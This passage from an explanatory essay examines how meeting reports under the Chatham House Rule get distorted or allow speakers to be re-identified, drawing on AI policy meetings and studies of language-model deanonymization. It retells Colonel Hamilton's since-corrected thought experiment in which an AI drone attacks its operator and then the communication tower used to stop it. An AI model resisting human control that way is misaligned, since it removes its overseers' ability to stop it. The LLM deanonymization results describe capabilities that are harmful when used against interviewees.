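"Questioned" is already ambiguous, since it can mean that the executives asked Amodei something or that they doubted him. "Lobbied" implies that they were trying to change what he did, but the text below that headline describes only questions and an answer.

The Korean headline combines two exchanges into one fight, with Huang and Mark Zuckerberg on one side and Amodei on the other. According to 凤凰网's longer summary, Zuckerberg replied mildly to Amodei during the lunch, and the questions from Huang and others came afterwards. The headline also raises the question of whether people's convictions about AI depend on how close they are to the US government, which supplies a motive for the fight. The question is reasonable for a columnist, but the Journal's sources did not answer it, according to the summaries.

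Stan's text states that The Next Web had not independently verified the account, a caveat that the headlines cannot include. But it puts the questioning "at Tuesday's White House lunch" and leaves out the smaller meeting in the Roosevelt Room, so its readers would assume that about two dozen chief executives could confirm the story.

### A thought experiment that became a test

The best-known error in a meeting report was made before other outlets repeated it. The meeting was a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on the future of air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. It was not confidential. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, count just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates, some of them from the media.

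One of the speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the society's summary of his talk on a blog on 1 June (Willison (2023)). In that passage, an AI-controlled drone in "one simulated test" had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. Hamilton also described a second stage, in which the drone lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop it.

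Nobody had run such a test. Gizmodo Australia reports that when the technology site Motherboard asked about it, the society replied that Hamilton "admits he 'mis-spoke'". He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

Hamilton's statement was wrong, but if that explanation is right, the summary accurately recorded what he told the audience. A simulation would have been evidence of how an actual AI system behaved, while a thought experiment shows only what somebody thinks a system might do. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and many researchers who worry about AI would agree, but they could not cite his story as an experimental result.

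The correction was possible because the summary named Hamilton. Leaving out names protects speakers, but it also makes their mistakes harder to correct. If the conference had used the Chatham House Rule, the summary might have read "one participant described a simulated test in which a drone attacked its operator". A reporter could still have asked the society about it, but could not have sought a denial from the right person at the Air Force. Hamilton might also have decided that correcting an anonymous remark wasn't worth revealing that he had made it.

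### How far corrections travelled

Willison added an update directly below the quotation explaining that the test was a thought experiment, so readers of the page see the claim and the correction together. Daily Kos also added the correction to the text of *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, including Hamilton's statement that "We've never run that experiment", but left the headline unchanged. "Frags" is military slang for killing one's own officer, so people who see only the headline read about a killing that did not happen even in a simulation.

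The Verge corrected its New Orleans article twice. The first version named the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, as a signatory of the declaration. The signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. According to the correction, the wrong information came from FLI, the meeting's host. The second correction changed the description of Joe Allen, an attendee, to a senior fellow at the advocacy group Humans First.

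Neither correction reached every rewrite. AI Productivity still listed "AFL-CIO" representatives the following week, although FLI's press release by then named the Tech Institute. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* has the right institute but calls Allen a co-founder of Humans First. AI Chief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* makes the same mistake about Allen. These details suggest that both sites worked from an earlier version of The Verge's article, and that Attack of the Fanboy copied it between the two corrections.

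A rewrite can also make an error harder to notice. The Verge's list of signatories included the "Screen Writers Guild", a name that American screenwriters' main union gave up decades ago. FLI's press release names the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, but no writers' union, so Nguyen may have confused the two. Attack of the Fanboy shortened the name to "the Writers Guild", which is what people call the screenwriters' union today, and so removed the outdated wording that might have alerted a reader to the mistake.

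A copy of The Verge's text that includes both corrections still has "In early January". FLI had a good reason to get the AFL-CIO's name right, because a large federation would not want to be listed on a declaration it had not signed. Perhaps nobody cared enough about a three-week difference in the date to ask for a third correction.

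## Whether unnamed speakers can be identified

Leaving a speaker's name out of a report protects the speaker only if readers cannot work out who it was. Identifying the speaker in this way, called re-identification, does not require a leak, because a reader may have the participant list, the speaker's published articles and an AI model that can search the web for more.

### Participant lists published beside the report

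The OECD held the first meeting of its Expert Group on AI Futures on 13 July 2023, under the Chatham House Rule. The OECD's published notes attach no names to the experts' opinions, but they end with a list of 54 participants and their employers. Chatham House advises against circulating such lists, but the experts had probably agreed to publication, because the OECD also publishes the group's membership.

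The participant list shows that seven participants worked for large technology companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, which helps readers interpret the disagreement over open-source AI models in the notes. It also gives anyone trying to identify a speaker a complete set of candidates. The notes separate the points on which experts converged from six that individual speakers raised, so a reader can tell which opinions probably belong to one person.

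Two further suggestions came from members who missed the meeting and sent written comments. The group had 54 experts, and the 54 names on the attendance list include four OECD staff, so at least four experts were presumably absent. Anyone who compared the membership with the attendance would have far fewer possible sources for these two suggestions than for anything said in the room. Both suggestions were bland, so identifying who made them would do little harm, but the OECD could have avoided the problem by mixing the written comments with the rest.

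Participant lists can also be wrong. St George's House published one with 35 names for its October 2023 consultation on AI, one more than in its report. Perhaps somebody dropped out at the last minute, in which case a reader using the longer list could attribute an opinion to a person who wasn't there. The list has two people from the Ministry of Defence, so a remark by "a defence official" would have had only two likely sources. The report mostly uses "we", which avoids this problem but doesn't show who held which view.

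### Thirty guests and one published article

Suppose that 30 people attend a workshop, and the host publishes their names with a report in which "an industry participant" argued that companies should not have to disclose failed safety tests. Without the label, a reader with no other information would give each attendee a 1 in 30 chance of being the speaker. Only five attendees work in industry, so the label raises the chance for each of them to 1 in 5. One of the five, an engineer, made the same argument in an article last year.

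The more unusual the opinion is, the more the article helps identify the speaker. If Varga was six times as likely as each of the other four to voice it at the workshop, the chance that he was the speaker is 6/(6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 60 percent. If the opinion is common in industry and he was only twice as likely to voice it, the chance is 2/6, or 33 percent. If hardly anyone else holds it and he was 50 times as likely, the chance is 50/54, or 93 percent.

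A newspaper should not name Varga as the speaker on a 60 percent chance, but his colleagues may well believe it was him. There would be a 40 percent chance that they were blaming him for someone else's remark, perhaps because the real speaker had read his article. He could deny it, but if people believed him, the chance for each of the other four would rise from 10 to 25 percent. Even if he remembered who had spoken, the Rule would forbid him to clear himself by naming that person.

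Guests who publish only their own remarks, as the Cooperative AI Foundation did after the Athens Roundtable, can also help outsiders guess who made the other remarks. Lord Widgery made the same point about cabinet ministers.

### What language models can work out from anonymous text

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI had conducted with professionals about how they use AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A language model with web search found the publication in six of them. Some of the six were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the scientist exactly. The model also assigned high confidence to a seventh match, but Li checked it by hand and did not count it. Each attempt took about four minutes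 and cost less than 50 cents.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists. Their system named 11, and they judged nine names right and two wrong. They could not be certain because the scientists' real names are not public, so they also tested the system on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles. They removed the names and links before the test. The system correctly identified 67 percent of these users and named the wrong person for 7 percent. People who link their accounts have not tried to hide, so they are easier to find than most.

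In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) solved the missing answers problem by having a model write 822 imitation interviews based on public information about real people. The five most successful AI systems each identified the person being imitated in about 48 percent of the interviews. Without web search, three models identified between 15 and 28 percent using only what they had learned in training.

Most of the names the models proposed were wrong. Even the six strongest systems got only 18 to 45 percent of their names right. But of the names these systems marked as high-confidence, 89 to 97 percent were right, so somebody who ignored the weaker guesses would seldom identify the wrong person.

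Removing names gave only partial protection. Wen and Li studied 143 interviews that at least one model had identified. The average success rate on these was 75 percent. It fell to 62 percent when software masked names and similar details, and to 46 percent when the text was also paraphrased. Replacing true details with false ones reduced it to 34 percent, but a host could hardly do that to a meeting report. A job, a project and a period of time, described in ordinary words, can be enough to identify someone.

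These high rates come from people who had put a lot about themselves online. When Wen and Li searched for matches to all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found convincing matches for 43, or 3.4 percent. That is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary professional, although people who attend AI workshops probably publish more than most. Li also warns that the risk grows with time, as participants publish more and models improve. A host who checks a report against what is online today therefore can't rule out that a speaker will be identified later.

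### Why a meeting summary is harder to trace

None of these studies tested meeting summaries. Each imitation interview contains about 800 words from one person, much of it about that person's work. A speaker in a meeting report may get one sentence, in the rapporteur's words, and readers cannot tell which other sentences came from the same speaker. The paraphrasing that Wen and Li tested also changed only 1.5 percent of the characters.

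Speakers are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in one film forum with their comments in others, limiting the matches they accepted so that nine out of ten were correct. They identified 3 percent of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. One sentence about AI policy is closer to the one-film case. A report that called the speakers "Participant A" and "Participant B" throughout would be much riskier, because readers could collect each person's remarks.

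A participant list makes re-identification easier by reducing the candidates from everyone online to a few dozen, but it may help a good system less than expected. When Lermen and colleagues matched professional profiles to Hacker News accounts, cutting the candidates from 89,000 to 1,000 raised the success rate only from 55 to 68 percent. They did not test a list of 30, but even a short list helps little if anyone on it could have said the sentence.

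Sentences with a detail that points to one organisation, like the months in Ruth Ansell's invented remark, are probably most at risk. People in the field can often trace these without software. Ordinary sentences are less likely to be traced to the right person, but no less likely to be attributed to the wrong one. When one of Wen and Li's models had the right person in its search results but did not choose them, it named somebody else in 82 percent of cases.

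### What a stored transcript changes

A transcript with the names removed is much more like those interviews than a summary is. Some hosts now make such transcripts, as the organisers of the Athens Roundtable did. The Chatham House Rule does not mention recording, and Chatham House's code of conduct, which explains how to apply the Rule, does not cover AI transcription.

Many transcription apps label the speakers. If a guest uses one that sends the conversation to an outside company, that company receives a record of who said what. The Rule was supposed to prevent this, but a guest might think it permits the app because participants may use what they hear.

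Other hosts have written their own rules. Wilton Park, the British foreign ministry's conference centre, forbids participants to record without permission in its *Event format and guidelines*. *Recording transcription policy*, from the American trade association IRI, bans members from using AI notetakers even for their own purposes, because the record could be "misattributed, taken out of context, or shared". Resources for the Future, an American research institute, uses the Chatham House Rule for some events and describes its practice in *Chatham House Rule*. *AI Notetaking Policy* (2026) covers meetings of ATIS, a telecommunications industry group.

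| Host | What the host may record | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wilton Park | Audio only if agreed in advance | A report that attributes views to nobody |
| Resources for the Future | The discussion, for note-taking, without speakers' identities | Confidential notes, which participants can request |
| IRI | The discussion, for minutes, if staff notify members first | Minutes, and any transcript stays with the staff |
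| ATIS | The discussion, for notes, with notice in the agenda | Notes only, because staff delete the transcript |

These rules protect against different risks. Leaving out the speakers' identities, as Resources for the Future does, keeps a thief or a careless employee from finding a list of who said what, but someone may still be able to identify the speakers from their words. Deleting the transcript removes that risk, but also removes the best evidence of whether the notes are accurate.

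Under World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, staff at a meeting hosted by others may let the host transcribe with its own AI tool only if the subject is not confidential and they treat everything they share as public (Pujari, 2026, *External facing*). For meetings the WHO hosts, the guidance permits only approved tools. An official who followed this advice at a closed AI workshop would have to object to the host's recording or say nothing confidential. Harvard's *AI Assistant Guidelines* likewise warn that meeting assistants may "stifle conversation and open inquiry". The Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts suggests that this worry is reasonable.

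Hosts can also lose control of transcripts. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that outside vendors may hold the searchable archives, labeled by speaker, that AI meeting tools create. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Meeting Tools Pose Privacy Risks as Offices Boost Technology* (2025) reports lawyers' warnings that people suing a company could demand its transcripts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cahill Discusses A.I. Note Takers in Corporate Meetings* (2026) describes a legal ethics opinion that tells lawyers to check for this risk and find out whether the vendor trains AI on the data. A promise under the Chatham House Rule would probably not stop a court from ordering a host to hand over a transcript. If anyone had transcribed DeepMind's 2015 board meeting at SpaceX, the lawyers in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI would have had good reason to ask for the transcript.

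A transcript would still have settled much of the disagreement between Musk's and Demis Hassabis's biographers. But transcripts can contain errors. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* warns that the recording, transcript, AI summary and approved minutes of one meeting can differ in wording and attribution. If transcription software credits a remark to the wrong person, readers may trust that mistake more than they would trust a guest's memory.

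### What readers need and what speakers relied on

Albert accepts that some speakers need the Rule, but also objects that "It matters who said what!" If a company lobbyist says that the public should trust companies more, a reader should weigh the remark differently than if it came from a consumer group. Expertise matters too, because a claim that somebody could remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon is much stronger from a person who has done it.

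In its script for one group of interviewees, Anthropic assured them that their words "won't be personally attributed to you". When Li reported the matches, the company replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had removed details only as a courtesy. Even if both claims are true, an interviewee could have expected more protection.

Chatham House summarises the spirit of the Rule as sharing information without revealing "the identity of who said it". The Rule binds the people at the meeting, but not an outsider who works out a speaker's name from the published report. Guests therefore depend on the host to publish a report that does not make this easy.

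Not every speaker wants anonymity. Albert says that when a good idea ends up in a report, the person who had it gets no credit outside the room, which makes it harder to build a reputation as an expert. Albert expects this to do the most harm to people who are already denied credit because of sexism and racism. Commenters on *Announcing the Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, which announced an invitation-only event for the effective altruism movement, disagreed even about whether to publish the guest list. One thought some guests would have stayed away if the list were public, and another replied that recent scandals had shown the importance of transparency.

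### Remedies and their costs

Hosts could give speakers' roles instead of their names. "A company employee objected" gives the reader a reason for caution that "one participant objected" does not. The Rule forbids revealing affiliations, so participants would have to agree to this beforehand. Albert notes that this works only if enough people in the room share the role, and Varga's case shows that five may be too few. A host could publish either the roles or the participant list but not both, although a guest might still pass the list on. Hosts could also report the conflict of interest itself, as in "a participant whose employer would have to comply". This gives readers the most important information, but it also works only if several people fit the description.

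Opt-in attribution lets speakers take credit if they want it. Wilton Park lets people speak on the record, and the chair announces this at the start of the session. The discussion that follows is again unattributable. In *On the Chatham House Rule*, Scott Garrabrant suggests that participants could instead waive the Rule at the end of an event if they are happy for their remarks to be public. A commenter disliked the idea of ending with bureaucracy. Choosing afterwards also lets people claim only the remarks that went well.

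When some guests agree to be named, the others become easier to identify. If 20 of the 30 guests agree to attribution for everything they say, each unattributed remark must come from one of the other ten. If four of the five industry guests agree, any remark the report attributes to an unnamed industry guest must come from the fifth. A host could avoid this by naming speakers only for prepared talks, but the debate would remain as hard to judge as before.

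Participants could also review the draft before publication. They are the most likely to notice that a date or phrase identifies them, and they can correct misunderstandings. But review takes time, and some may use it to soften or remove remarks they regret. If each of 30 guests had one sentence removed from a report of 100 sentences, the report would lose nearly a third of its text. The host could limit this by accepting only corrections and objections about identification, but it would then have to refuse some requests from people it hopes to invite again.

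Delayed release makes readers wait the longest but gives them the most information, because a full transcript with names would let them check both the summary and the speakers' interests. The host would have to warn the guests and then keep the transcript safe for years. A five-year delay like the Federal Reserve's would be very long for AI, because a transcript published at the end of 2026 would come from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. It would be useful to historians but too late for a government deciding what to regulate now. A one-year delay would be more useful to that government, but many of the speakers would still have the same employers.
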